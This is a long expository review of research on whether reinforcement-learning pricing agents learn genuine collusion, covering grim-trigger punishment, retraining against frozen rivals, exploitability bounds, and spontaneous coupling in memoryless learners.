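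In another audit, each agent faced a scripted rival playing grim trigger, which cooperates until it is undercut. Play began as if both had just charged the cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents undercut the rival, and they never cooperated again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. That seems right, but an equilibrium strategy does not require such a model. For example, an agent using grim trigger to collude at 1.78 would treat any other starting price as a deviation, charge 1.47 and start the same permanent price war.

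Two further audits have a similar weakness. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the agents responded to a forced price rise much as they did to a cut, but grim trigger does that too. Their responses to different rival prices were only loosely related to the most profitable one-period responses, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. But a punishment strategy has no reason to follow those responses, and grim trigger, for example, answers almost every price with the same low one.

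The remaining audit rules out the simple explanation that the tables are too small to hold a punishment strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such strategies into tables of the same size. One charged the Nash price until the rival stopped undercutting and then went back to colluding, while the other kept charging the Nash price permanently. Both worked as intended against a rival that undercut for five periods.

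#### Unfamiliar partners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen agents from different training runs. Averaged over all 225 starting states, the price index fell from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 with a new one. In 7.4 percent of the 2,000 new pairings, prices were below the one-shot Nash level.

The index fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. If two such agents both started at that price, they would stay there, because each agent's table tells it to charge that price again. When they start from other prices, they usually fail to return to it, because the path each agent learned depended on its old partner's responses.

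This is good evidence that the agents have not learned a general method of colluding. It does not show that the original pairs were out of equilibrium, because equilibrium is a property of a pair. Two grim-trigger agents from different pairs, one that had learned to collude at 1.78 and the other at 1.82, would also drop to 1.47 if they played each other.

#### Larger tables

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the agents miss profitable plans because, as exploration fades, they mostly visit a few familiar states and stop updating the rest of their tables. The researchers predicted that a finer price grid would spread the same experience over more states and weaken coordination. The price index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

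The results for the finest grids may have little to do with coordination. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is also the best price against a rival that prices at random. If the tables began with the starting values that Calvano and colleagues used, an agent would choose 1.58 before learning anything. With 200 prices, each table has eight million cells, so two million periods of training leave most of them at their starting values. The prices also hardly varied between pairs, as we would expect if they came from the starting values.

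The best-response results come from the 15-price grid, where this problem does not arise because each cell is updated almost 600 times on average. However, they cover only one demand formula, one discount factor and one learning method. The argument that play must eventually repeat also requires a finite number of states, so it does not apply to neural networks that can set any price.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

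Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that training produces a self-confirming equilibrium, which would explain why the agents keep strategies that are not best responses to each other. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the concept in 1993. Each agent's strategy in such an equilibrium is a best response to what it believes its rival would do, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires a best response to what the rival would actually do. The belief has to be correct only in the states that play reaches. For example, a firm might keep its price high because it wrongly expects a cut to start a ruinous price war, and it won't discover the mistake unless it cuts its price.

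A Q-learning agent has no beliefs about its rival, only estimates of what its own prices will earn. The concept can still apply if some belief would justify the agent's strategy. For example, keeping the price at 1.78 would be a best response for an agent that expected its rival to answer any change by charging 1.43 forever. A cut would then earn at most 0.353 once and 0.204 in every later period, or about 4.2 in total, compared with 6.44 from staying at 1.78.

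The term "self-confirming equilibrium" therefore applies here, but it would apply to almost any pair of agents with steady high prices. Two agents that always charge the monopoly price could qualify if each wrongly believed that the other would punish a deviation. The concept explains how exploitable strategies can persist, but we cannot infer from it how exploitable they are or whether they include any punishment.

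With two firms, prices alone canndistinguish a self-confirming equilibrium from a Nash equilibrium. Replacing each agent's strategy with the one its rival believes it has leaves prices on the equilibrium path unchanged, because the beliefs are correct there. Neither agent would gain by deviating, because its rival would now respond as it expected. The new pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium with the same prices, and it differs from the old pair only in states that play never reaches.

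The agents tried many single price cuts during training, and in 92 percent of the trained pairs the most tempting cut loses money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's conclusion that collusion survives "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay" is therefore too strong for single cuts. It fits longer plans better. Q-learning can discover a plan one step at a time, as the value of a good state gradually passes back to the states that lead to it. But the agent must visit each of those states repeatedly after the rival's responses have settled, and by then the agents have almost stopped exploring.

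## What does retraining against a fixed strategy prove?

Retraining lets an agent search again for profitable strategies it missed while both agents were learning. A researcher freezes one agent's strategy, restarts the other's exploration, trains that agent until its strategy settles again, and compares its profit before and after. If its profit has risen, the agent has probably found a better response to its rival.

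When strategies are stored in small tables, exact dynamic programming can show with certainty whether a better strategy exists against the fixed one. Retraining also works for neural networks and for markets whose profit function the researcher doesn't know. It also shows whether an ordinary learning program could find the better strategy, which matters if firms are likely to use such a program.

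### Why freezing the rival helps

The proof that Q-learning finds the optimum requires a fixed environment, and freezing the rival's strategy provides one. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) explains that any reinforcement-learning method can then be used to look for a best response.

For the proof to apply, the learner must also keep updating every cell it can reach and see everything its rival reacts to. The second condition holds in the standard market, where both agents see the same two prices. Nothing in that market is random once the rival is frozen, so the argument is short. Suppose that no reachable cell is off by more than M. An update keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate, whose error is at most M. The rest comes from the profit just earned, which is exact, plus δ times another estimate whose error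 is at most M. The error of the updated cell is therefore at most

(1 − α)M + αδM = (1 − α(1 − δ))M

With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, this is 0.9925M, so the learner's largest error shrinks by at least 0.75 percent each time it has updated every reachable cell once.

The errors must eventually vanish, but the guaranteed rate is slow. Cutting the largest error to a hundredth of its size could take about 610 such rounds. Under the exploration schedule of Calvano and colleagues, random prices would bring a restarted learner to each reachable cell only a few dozen times on average. Learning is usually faster than the worst case, but the proof does not guarantee the result of a run of ordinary length.

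### Retraining against colluding rivals

Courthoud first trains pairs of Q-learning agents until their strategies settle. He then restarts one agent's exploration, so that it prices almost entirely at random at first and gradually returns to the prices with the highest estimated value. He keeps the rival's Q-table fixed. The retrained agent ends up with a higher profit when the rival comes from a colluding pair, but not when the rival always charges the one-shot Nash price.

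The second result is a useful check on the procedure, but game theory guarantees it. The best reply to a Nash price is the Nash price, and the learner has no reason to look further ahead when its rival never reacts.

Retraining is not always a reliable test for collusion. Courthoud proposes it on the grounds that the learner gains only if the agents were colluding. But two agents that play grim trigger at 1.78 are colluding, and a regulator who relied on the test would clear them, because at δ = 0.95 their strategies are an equilibrium and a retrained agent would gain nothing. The regulator would also accuse two agents that always charge the monopoly price, since a retrained agent would gain 22 percent, even though they have no punishment scheme.

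A gain from retraining is evidence that an agent was not playing a best response. Retraining is therefore a good test for equilibrium but a poor one for collusion. On equilibrium, Courthoud's results agree with the exact calculation by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who found an average gain of 17.5 percent.

Courthoud concedes that regulators could hardly order firms to retrain their software, because the firm would have to charge unprofitable prices for a long time while all its competitors stopped learning. He therefore tries a version of the test that uses only one agent's own records. During normal training, the agent tries many prices at random and records the resulting profit and the rival's reaction. Courthoud takes the most recent trial for every state and price, calculates the best strategy these records imply, and plays it against the actual rival.

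The results are noisier. In the standard market, the new strategy charged clearly lower prices but did not earn significantly more, which Courthoud attributes to overfitting. One likely reason is that the latest record for a rarely visited state dates from when the rival behaved differently. A strategy that looks better on old records but earns no more in play is not evidence for or against collusion being an equilibrium.

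### Agents that punish themselves

Courthoud also trained agents that could see only their own last price. These agents could not respond to anything a rival did, so they could not punish an undercut. Each agent chose from five prices, and μ was 0.05 instead of 0.25, which makes customers much quicker to switch to the cheaper product. Across 100 simulations, prices and profits still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

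When Courthoud forced one agent to undercut, its rival carried on as before. The punishment came entirely from the undercutting agent's own strategy, which led it to cut its price further, earn less than usual for a few periods, and then return to its old price.

The demand formula shows how this can work when μ is 0.05. Suppose both agents charge 1.70 and earn 0.350 per period. An agent that undercuts to 1.58 takes most of the market and earns 0.532. If it went straight back to 1.70, it would be 0.18 better off. But if its table sets its price at 1.20 for the next two periods, it earns only 0.200 in each, because it already had nearly all the customers and the lower price removes most of its margin. Over the three periods it earns a discounted total of 0.90, compared with 1.00 if it had never cut its price.

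A forced-deviation test would count this cut as unprofitable and the pair as stable. But if the agent kept charging 1.58, its rival would never react, and the agent's discounted profit would rise from 6.99 to 10.63. The pair is far from a Nash equilibrium, even if we allow only strategies that ignore the rival's price. Retraining reveals this immediately, and Courthoud reports that the retrained agent learned to earn more.

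According to Courthoud, self-punishment persists because exploration fades. To discover that a low price is worth keeping, an agent must try it and then, in the next period, try a price other than the self-punishing one. When ε has fallen to 1 percent, two experiments in a row happen about once in 10,000 periods. The agent therefore keeps testing single price cuts and finding them unprofitable.

Courthoud argues that this behaviour meets Harrington's definition of collusion. It fits the words of the definition better than the idea behind them, because one firm's price has no effect on its rivals' later prices. The result does count against Harrington's proposal that, in a market this simple, the law could prohibit programs that condition their prices on rivals' past prices, because these agents would comply and still charge high prices.

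### What a gain refutes

Courthoud concludes that collusive strategies are not subgame perfect. If an agent retrained against its rival's fixed strategy earns more when play starts from the prices the two had settled on, their original strategies are not even a Nash equilibrium.

Courthoud compares profits after convergence, which can mislead because it leaves out profits lost on the way to the new prices. Suppose an agent used to earn 0.322 per period and earns 0.330 after retraining, but moving from the old prices to the new ones takes five periods of price war at 0.25. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, total discounted profits are 6.24 if the agent moves and 6.44 if it stays. The learner may end up at the new prices only because random exploration took it there. In this example, the new profit would have to be at least 0.343, or 6.5 percent above the old one, to show that the old strategy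 is not part of a Nash equilibrium. A better test would start the retrained strategy from the old prices and add up discounted profits from the first period.

If the retrained agent gains only when play starts from a state that normal play never reaches, the two strategies can still be a Nash equilibrium, but they are not subgame perfect. With tit-for-tat in the two-price game, for example, a patient learner gains nothing when play starts at the usual prices, but it gains by keeping its price high after a rival has just undercut it.

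### What a failure to gain is worth

Researchers who study games such as poker and Go use the same procedure to estimate exploitability, which *ApproxED* (2023) defines as how much players can benefit from changing their strategies unilaterally. For agent i and starting state s, it is

E_i(s) = max V_i(σ′, σ_j; s) − V_i(σ_i, σ_j; s)

where the maximum is over all strategies σ′ the agent could use. Retraining replaces this maximum with the profit of one learned strategy. That profit cannot exceed the maximum, so the estimated gain is a lower bound. A positive estimate refutes a best response, while an estimate of zero is compatible with any amount of exploitability.

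Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) show in *Approximate Exploitability* how far the bound can fall short. They trained a learner, helped by a search over future moves, against simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. They compared it with an older method that searches a few moves ahead using a poker-specific rule of thumb.

| Opponent's strategy | Share of the possible gain found by the learner | Share found by the poker search |
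|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Neither method is better against every opponent. The poker search does well against the opponent that always calls because its rule of thumb assumes that behaviour. It does badly against random play, where the exploiter has to plan several moves ahead.

In chess, the learner exploited an opponent from early in training but failed against later versions. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. Pricing agents are less likely to get stuck this way, because every price earns some profit and small improvements are visible. But a learner can still settle for a modest gain and miss a larger one that begins with several unprofitable periods.

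In Go, the learner beat a strong program in an unexpected way, by steering games towards final positions that the program evaluated incorrectly. Timbers and colleagues suspect that such positions had appeared only early in the program's training, and that it had since lost the ability to evaluate them. A price agent's table can have the same weakness if entries left over from early training let a rival steer the agent into charging too much.

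An attacker that explores systematically is less likely to miss a more profitable sequence of prices. A frozen Q-learning agent always responds to the same prices in the same way, so an attacker needs to visit a state only once to record the agent's response. The attacker in Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye's *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (2023) starts with random prices, then repeatedly takes the shortest route to the nearest state it hasn't visited. Once it has seen every state it can reach, it calculates its most profitable sequence of prices. Against an agent like those of Calvano and colleagues, in a market with prices from 0 to 1 and no costs, this took at most 1,562 periods. The attacker then earned 0.363 per period and its rival earned 0.229. Even an attacker with perfect knowledge of the rival's strategy could not have earned more, whatever the starting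 prices.

These profits measure how exploitable the frozen strategy is, but they do not directly measure how much profit a colluding pair forgoes, since Rocher and colleagues describe the starting point as a competitive equilibrium. They last only while the rival's strategy stays frozen. When the rival retrained, it recovered its profits, and when the two firms retrained in turn, profits slowly declined overall. The rival's ability to adapt does not weaken the test, because the definition of Nash equilibrium also holds the rival's strategy fixed.

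### A stronger retraining test

Researchers need to train more than one learner before treating a failure to gain as evidence of equilibrium, because different algorithms, and different random seeds of the same algorithm, miss different opportunities. They should use the largest gain that any learner finds. If the market is random, they should recalculate that gain on fresh play, because the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the true gain. They should also test each learner against a rival with a known weakness. If a learner cannot find the 22 percent gain available against a rival that always charges the monopoly price, its failure to gain against another strategy should not count as evidence of equilibrium.

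Each agent needs to be retrained separately while the others' strategies stay fixed. In den Boer and colleagues' example of a price war without an equilibrium, the firm with the strategy CCDC would gain nothing from retraining, but its rival would gain 9 percent.

To test whether punishments are credible, the researcher has to freeze the agent that undercut and retrain the punisher, starting it repeatedly from the state just after the undercut. If the punisher learns to forgive or to punish less, and earns more as a result, the original punishment was not credible. Retraining only from the usual prices can miss this, as the tit-for-tat example shows. To test for subgame perfection, the researcher also has to retrain from every other off-path state.

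The amount of training a learner needs to exploit a strategy is also informative. Timbers and colleagues suggest using it to judge an agent's strength, and their Go program became harder to exploit when it had more time to search. If a standard program can exploit a pricing strategy within a few thousand periods, the strategy is unlikely to last long in a market with capable rivals. It might last if only an exact calculation can beat it.

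Retraining against a fixed strategy isn't worth doing when the best response can be computed exactly. For a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues report that computing the exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning one takes 150 seconds, about five million times as long.

Some of the tools built around learned best responses do not carry over to pricing. Lanctot and colleagues use learned best responses to construct strategies as well as to test them. Their method, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly trains a new response to a mixture of the other players' earlier strategies and adds it to a pool. According to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), the theory behind this method centres on two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and its guarantees do not hold beyond them. Pricing is not zero-sum, since both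 firms gain from high prices.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is a recent example of work on learned best responses. Collusion research has been slower to adopt them. Frick, for instance, relied on forced price cuts.

### A fixed schedule is not a frozen strategy

In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained a learner against a fixed opponent in a different kind of market. Two trading agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. Every sale lowers the price, partly for that period and partly permanently, so each agent would like to sell before the other does. Both have low costs if they sell ten units per period, but in the competitive equilibrium both sell faster at the start and have higher costs.

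The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation. They see past prices and their own past trades within an episode, but not each other's trades. In all ten trained pairs, both agents had lower costs than in the competitive equilibrium, though not as low as with steady selling.

Koulouris and Campajola then averaged the agents' trades in each period and had a dummy opponent follow the resulting schedule whatever happened. In all ten runs, a new learner trained against this dummy had lower costs than if it had followed the same schedule itself.

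This test resembles Courthoud's but answers a different question. A frozen strategy no longer learns, but it still reacts because it prescribes an action for every state, whereas a fixed schedule does not react. In the duopoly, undercutting forever is profitable against a rival fixed at the monopoly price but not against a frozen grim-trigger rival, even though both rivals charge the same price until someone undercuts. A gain against the schedule therefore proves only that deviating is profitable when the opponent doesn't respond. Koulouris and Campajola state this distinction explicitly and use the learner only to find a tempting deviation.

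They next imposed the learner's first trade on one of the original agents and let both agents follow their frozen strategies from then on. The other agent sold more in periods 2 to 5 and less later, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still had much to sell. The adjustments were small, hundredths of a unit where an average trade is ten units, but so was the gain they had to cancel. If we write C_B for the deviating agent's cost without the deviation, C_0 for its cost when the other agent ignores the deviation, and C_R for its cost when the other agent reacts, then

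gain from deviating = C_B − C_0, and loss from the reaction = C_R − C_0

The loss was larger than the gain in all ten pairs, whichever agent deviated, and in every one of 10,000 test episodes.

This is strong evidence that the reaction deters this deviation. Koulouris and Campajola also check that the other agent's trades changed enough to account for the loss. This check adds little, because their derivation shows that the trades must have changed by at least that much whenever the loss exceeds the gain. The deviating agent returned to its learned strategy after one trade, so longer deviations remain untested. Training a new learner against the frozen, reacting agent would show whether any longer deviation is profitable.

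#### Could the punisher do better?

The punishing agent earned almost as much on average by reacting as it would have by keeping to its usual schedule. But Koulouris and Campajola sampled thousands of similar schedules for the punishing agent and found some that would have earned it more while hurting the deviating agent less.

They see this as a sign that the agent really is punishing, since it passes up profit and inflicts a larger loss. But the same finding counts against the punishment being credible, because after the deviation the punisher had a more profitable option against the strategy its opponent was using. Its own strategy was therefore not a best response in that state, and the pair of strategies is not subgame perfect. In a repeated pricing game, a punisher may sacrifice profit now for higher prices later. Here the cost of punishing is measured over the whole episode, and the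 agents carry no memory into the next one, so no later reward justifies the sacrifice.

A retrained punisher would therefore have reason to respond more mildly. This would matter for deterrence only if the milder response no longer cancelled the gain from deviating. The pair of strategies could still be a Nash equilibrium.

The known final period is another reason for doubt. As in the market for airline seats, collusion should unravel backward from that period unless some late stage of the game has more than one equilibrium.

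Koulouris and Campajola also looked for the deviation in the training records. They found that first trades close to the imposed one became more common until about episode 18,000 and then rarer, which they interpreted as deterrence taking hold. Declining exploration could produce the same pattern, because the agents draw their trades from a distribution that narrows over the first 30,000 episodes. If the distribution is centred slightly away from the deviation, narrowing first makes trades near the deviation more likely, then less likely as the deviation falls into the tail.

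### Computed deviations in electricity markets

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, calculate the deviating agent's bids instead of training a learner to find them. Four generators bid to supply power to a small grid that has seven connection points. Each sees its own output, its own profit and the price at every point, but not the other generators' bids. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected three of 18 combinations of demand, costs and grid limits for closer study. In all three, prices were well above the generators' costs, bids were not stuck at the permitted maximum, and at least one generator could have raised its immediate profit by bidding differently.

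After training, the researchers temporarily replaced one generator's strategy with the bid that would earn it the most immediately if the others repeated their latest bids. In the two low-demand scenarios, other generators lowered their bids, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and later returned to their old bids. In the medium-demand scenario, they hardly reacted, and the deviating generator kept its gain.

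When one firm becomes more aggressive, its competitors often do best to lower their own prices a little, even if they care only about today's profit, so a fall in the others' bids need not be punishment. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) calculates how large this ordinary reaction should be in a pricing duopoly, using the condition for the most profitable price under logit demand, (p_i − c)(1 − q_i) = μ, where c is the unit cost. In its simulations, a firm's best price falls by 0.29 to 0.43 for each unit by which a rival undercuts. The agents of Calvano and colleagues reacted far more strongly. When one cut its price from 1.78 to 1.58, the other dropped its price to about 1.55, more than matching the cut. The electricity study has no comparable benchmark.

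As a control, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. Bids did not fall systematically, but in the low-demand scenarios the reaction to a deviation disappeared. They conclude that the high bids depend partly on the grid, whose limits shield some generators from competition, and that the reactions are repeated-game behavior. The second conclusion is less secure, because an agent with hardly any memory can't respond to a rival's earlier bid, whether to punish it or simply to adapt.

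In a third experiment, the generators started from the trained outcome and took turns switching to the bid with the highest immediate profit. In the low-demand scenarios, the first to switch gained, but as the others followed, profits generally fell below their original level. This shows that the generators can lose profit by competing. The experiment doesn't test whether the trained strategies are an equilibrium, because it replaces all of them in turn. Two firms that always charge the monopoly price would produce the same pattern. The first to undercut would gain, but once both competed, they would earn less than before.

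Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices in the medium-demand scenario to structural market power, meaning that the grid allows generators to charge more even without collusion. Market power can be only part of the explanation. If the generators had been using it in a one-shot equilibrium, none could have gained by changing its bid, but one did gain and went unpunished. At least one trained strategy in this scenario was therefore not a best response.

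## Do high prices persist when punishment is impossible or removed?

An agent can punish a rival only if it can react to what the rival did, and the threat works only if the rival cares about later profits. Before training, researchers can remove the first condition by giving the agents no memory of past prices, which reduces each strategy to a single price, or the second by lowering the discount factor until no later loss outweighs an immediate gain. They can also leave both conditions in place and train the agents not to retaliate. If punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall to about the one-shot Nash level in all three cases. If they stay high, something other than punishment can produce high prices.

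### Less weight on the future, or no memory

Calvano and colleagues repeated their main experiment with discount factors (δ) from 0 to 1. As δ fell, the average profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35. Most of that 16 percent could arise without collusion, because two agents that settled on the grid price just above the one-shot Nash price would have a profit gain of almost 12 percent.

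Prices fell further than the theory requires. By the demand formula, two firms playing grim trigger can sustain a price of 1.78, with a profit gain of about 86 percent, whenever δ is above roughly 0.24. Strongly collusive equilibria still exist at δ = 0.35, but the agents do not find them. These equilibria may be harder to learn because a loss five periods away is discounted to half a percent of its value, so a punishment has to inflict nearly all its losses in the first two periods.

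As δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, although less patient agents should compete harder. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because δ also affects how fast the agents learn. Once an estimate has settled at π/(1 − δ), the latest profit makes up a share α(1 − δ) of each updated estimate. With α at 0.15, that share is 0.75 percent at δ = 0.95 and 15 percent at δ = 0. An impatient agent's estimates therefore vary much more with each period's profit, which can depend on a rival's random experiments. This explanation is plausible but untested. Lowering α along with δ to keep α(1 − δ) constant would test it.

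Agents without memory had profit gains only slightly above what the price grid alone produces. Calvano and colleagues conclude that their agents compete when competition is the only equilibrium, and that agents that charge more when other equilibria exist must therefore have learned more sophisticated strategies.

But removing memory also makes learning much easier. The table shrinks from 3,375 cells to 15, and under the same exploration schedule an agent tries each price at random about 17,000 times, compared with about 20 times per cell in the main experiment. Agents that overpriced only because they had explored their large tables too little would therefore also compete once they lost their memory. Lowering δ keeps the table at full size, but it simplifies learning in another way, because an impatient agent's estimates depend mostly on profits it observes directly. The two experiments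 show that these agents need both memory and patience to keep prices high. They are weaker evidence that the agents use memory and patience to punish, which the forced price cuts test more directly.

### High prices from agents that cannot punish

The memoryless agents in Waltman and Kaymak's *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), unlike some others, restrict output instead of competing. Waltman and Kaymak present Q-learning as one of the few learning models that can explain collusive behaviour where firms cannot punish each other. Calvano and colleagues attribute the restricted output to exploration that faded too quickly for the agents to learn properly.

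*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) varied what an agent learns from each period. Two firms sell identical products that cost 2 to make, and customers buy from the cheaper firm at any price up to 10. The agents have no memory and a discount factor of zero. Asynchronous learners update only their estimate for the price they charged. Synchronous learners also calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's price, and update all their estimates.

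In all 100 simulations, the synchronous learners settled on 2.13, a one-shot Nash price, after about 105 periods. The asynchronous learners settled on a median price of 8.34, and never below 5.06.

The asynchronous learners start with an estimate between 10 and 20 for each price, although no price can earn more than 8. Every price they try earns less than its estimate, so they try another. Eventually both may charge the same price in the same period. If half the market at that price earns each agent more than its current estimate for any other price, neither changes its price again. In one simulation this happened at 8.89, where each agent earned about 3.45. Either could have earned 6.79 by undercutting to 8.79, but its estimate for that price had fallen below 3.45 because it had tried it while its rival was charging less. An estimate that starts at 15 falls that far after 14 periods without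 a sale. Since the agent no longer charges 8.79, it never corrects the estimate.

A synchronous learner would correct this error, because it would calculate every period that a price of 8.79 would have earned a profit of 6.79. Asker and colleagues prove that when δ is zero, synchronous learners can settle only on a one-shot Nash equilibrium, while asynchronous learners can settle on any price on the grid.

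Random experiments lowered prices less than one might expect. Asker and colleagues let the asynchronous learners experiment at a declining rate for 10,000 periods. The median final price was 6.27 when the exploration rate ended at 10 percent and 4.15 when it ended at 40 percent. Prices were lower, all settling between 2.03 and 3.84, when the agents could infer that they would sell at least as much at a lower price. Adding competitors also reduced the share of simulations that ended above the one-shot Nash price, from 100 percent with two firms to 72 percent with three and 12 percent with five.

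Asker and colleagues then added memory and patience, using a coarser grid on which the highest one-shot Nash price is 2.51:

| Median final price | Memory, δ = 0 | Memory, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous learners | 8.75 | 10.00 |
| Synchronous learners | 2.51 at most | 6.25 |

Asynchronous learners' prices already cover over four-fifths of the gap between 2.51 and the monopoly price of 10 at δ = 0, where punishment cannot deter anyone. Asker and colleagues infer that much of the gap is unrelated to punishment. This comparison is only suggestive, because patient agents might reach high prices differently from impatient ones.

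For synchronous learners, the whole price increase depends on the weight they give to the future. But they may not have learned a credible punishment. When a synchronous learner evaluates a price cut, it calculates the immediate profit correctly and then adds its estimate of the next state's value. If it no longer visits that state, the estimate may still reflect its random starting value. A low starting value can deter a price cut as effectively as a threat, even if the rival would not retaliate.

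### How high prices return without memory

Asker and colleagues' agents get stuck at one price. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that memoryless agents can also keep returning to cooperation while still experimenting. Two Q-learning agents each have $2, which they can keep (D) or put into a shared pool (C). The pool grows by a factor g, and the agents split it equally. When g is 1.8, each agent earns $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, it earns $1.80 and the other earns $3.80. An agent always earns more by keeping its money, so both choosing D is the only equilibrium.

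With an exploration rate of 10 percent, an agent chooses its preferred action 95 percent of the time, so it updates the estimate for that action 19 times as often as the other. This produces a cycle:

1. Both agents prefer C. Now and then one tries D alone and earns 3.8. After enough of these experiments, its estimate for D rises above its estimate for C.
2. That agent switches to D. Its rival now earns 1.8 from C, and because the rival plays C almost every period, its estimate for C soon falls below its estimate for D. It switches too.
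3. Both now earn 2 from D, and their estimates for D fall quickly. Their estimates for C barely move, because they seldom try C, and still largely reflect the periods when both cooperated.
4. The estimates for D drop below those for C, and both agents return to C at nearly the same time. Neither has played C against D for long enough to learn how little it earns.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's payoff depends on what both do. In a continuous-time approximation in which both agents start with the same estimates, they prove that the cooperative outcome can exist only if the exploration rate is below

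1 − √((2 − g)/g)

which is about 67 percent when g is 1.8. Above that rate, the agents always learn to prefer D. Below it, the result depends on their starting estimates. At an exploration rate of 10 percent, the formula for the cooperative outcome implies that the agents prefer C about 99 percent of the time.

This dependence on the starting point may explain why the memoryless agents of Calvano and colleagues competed even though their exploration eventually faded to almost nothing. At first they priced almost entirely at random, and competition was the only outcome they could settle on. By the time they explored little enough to be able to settle on cooperation, they already estimated that competing was better.

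Banchio and Mantegazza regard spontaneous coupling as a form of collusion. They argue that from the outside it looks the same as a punishment scheme among firms that observe each other imperfectly, because in both cases an undercut is followed by a short price war and then a joint recovery. A forced-deviation test can tell the two apart if the researcher first freezes the strategies. Without this step, an agent that has no memory may appear to retaliate when it is only still learning.

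Their remedy is the same as Asker and colleagues'. An agent learns to choose D if it updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate, for example by calculating what each action would have earned. They prove this for any game in which every player has an action that is best whatever the others do.

Agents that experiment at the same time can also form misleading estimates. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied Upper Confidence Bound, a bandit algorithm that learns the average profit from each price and keeps no record of rivals' prices. It adds a bonus to its estimates for prices it has seldom tried. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, coordinated experiments kept prices high in that study.

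The standard demand formula shows why such timing matters. If both firms charge the one-shot Nash price of 1.473 and one alone raises its price to 1.60, it loses 26 percent of its sales and its profit falls from 0.223 to 0.210. If both raise their prices to 1.60 together, each loses only 4 percent of its sales and its profit rises to 0.272. Firms that always experiment together would therefore underestimate how many sales each would lose by raising its price alone. Abada and Lambin (2023) also attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to poor exploration.

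### Can one tell genuine from spurious collusion?

*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano et al., 2023) distinguishes two reasons why an agent might not undercut its rivals. Collusion is genuine if the agent expects them to retaliate, and spurious if the agent is missing an opportunity to earn more.

They argue that how agents explore determines which kind emerges. They trained Q-learning agents in a market like that of Asker and colleagues, with a unit cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 possible prices. Some agents explored at random, but less often over time. Others always chose the price with the highest estimate but started with inflated estimates, as Asker and colleagues' agents did.

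Without memory, the agents that explored at random almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest price above cost, and never settled more than one step above it. The agents with inflated estimates settled on much higher prices. The same contrast appeared when agents had memory but δ was close to zero. With a high δ, the randomly exploring agents earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit and punished forced price cuts. The agents with inflated estimates did not punish such cuts when they lacked memory or had a δ close to zero.

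These results show that Q-learning does not inevitably lead memoryless agents to high prices. But random exploration does not always prevent cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents, whose estimates had also started too high, still cooperated while exploring at random 10 percent of the time.

The labels "genuine" and "spurious" are easy to apply when an experiment rules out effective punishment, because any high price must then be spurious. They are harder to apply to a single run with patient agents that remember past prices. Calvano and colleagues report averages over 1,000 simulations. Their two definitions also call for different tests: forcing a price cut shows whether the rival retaliates, while calculating a best response shows whether the agent could earn more with another strategy. In most of the pairs trained by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a single price cut lost money even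 though at least one agent had a more profitable strategy available, so these runs would be genuine by the first test and spurious by the second. The first test can also mislead when the loss after a cut comes entirely from the deviating agent's own later prices, as with Courthoud's self-punishing agents.

A more informative test would compare how much the agent could gain from the best possible plan against the rival's frozen strategy and against a rival that always charges its usual price. Retaliation would explain why the agent keeps its price high if it could gain only against the rival with the fixed price, but would not be a deterrent if the agent could gain as much against the frozen strategy.

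Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs do badly by this measure. On average, the best plan gained more against the real rivals than it would have against a rival that always charged the average price, although part of the difference may come from pairs with unequal prices.

### Training agents not to retaliate

Removing memory or patience changes the whole learning problem. Sivachandran and Paleja instead keep both and penalise retaliation during training, using a two-part method called CURB.

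The first part reduces an agent's reward when its prices depend on what its rival charged in the previous period. The program looks at the last 500 periods and separates those that followed a low rival price from those that followed a high one, with the rival's median price as the dividing line. The agent's reward is then

profit − λ × ½ Σ |f_low(p) − f_high(p)|

where f_low(p) and f_high(p) are the shares of each group of periods in which the agent charged p, and the sum runs over all prices. The term after λ is 0 if the agent prices the same way in both groups and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. Profits are scaled so that the monopoly profit is 1. At λ = 0.2, the penalty can therefore reach 0.2 per period, compared with a gain of 0.34 from moving from the one-shot Nash price to the monopoly price.

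In the second part, each agent receives five invented experiences every 100 periods. In each one, it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate. Sivachandran and Paleja include these because two agents that have stopped reacting to each other might both keep charging the monopoly price.

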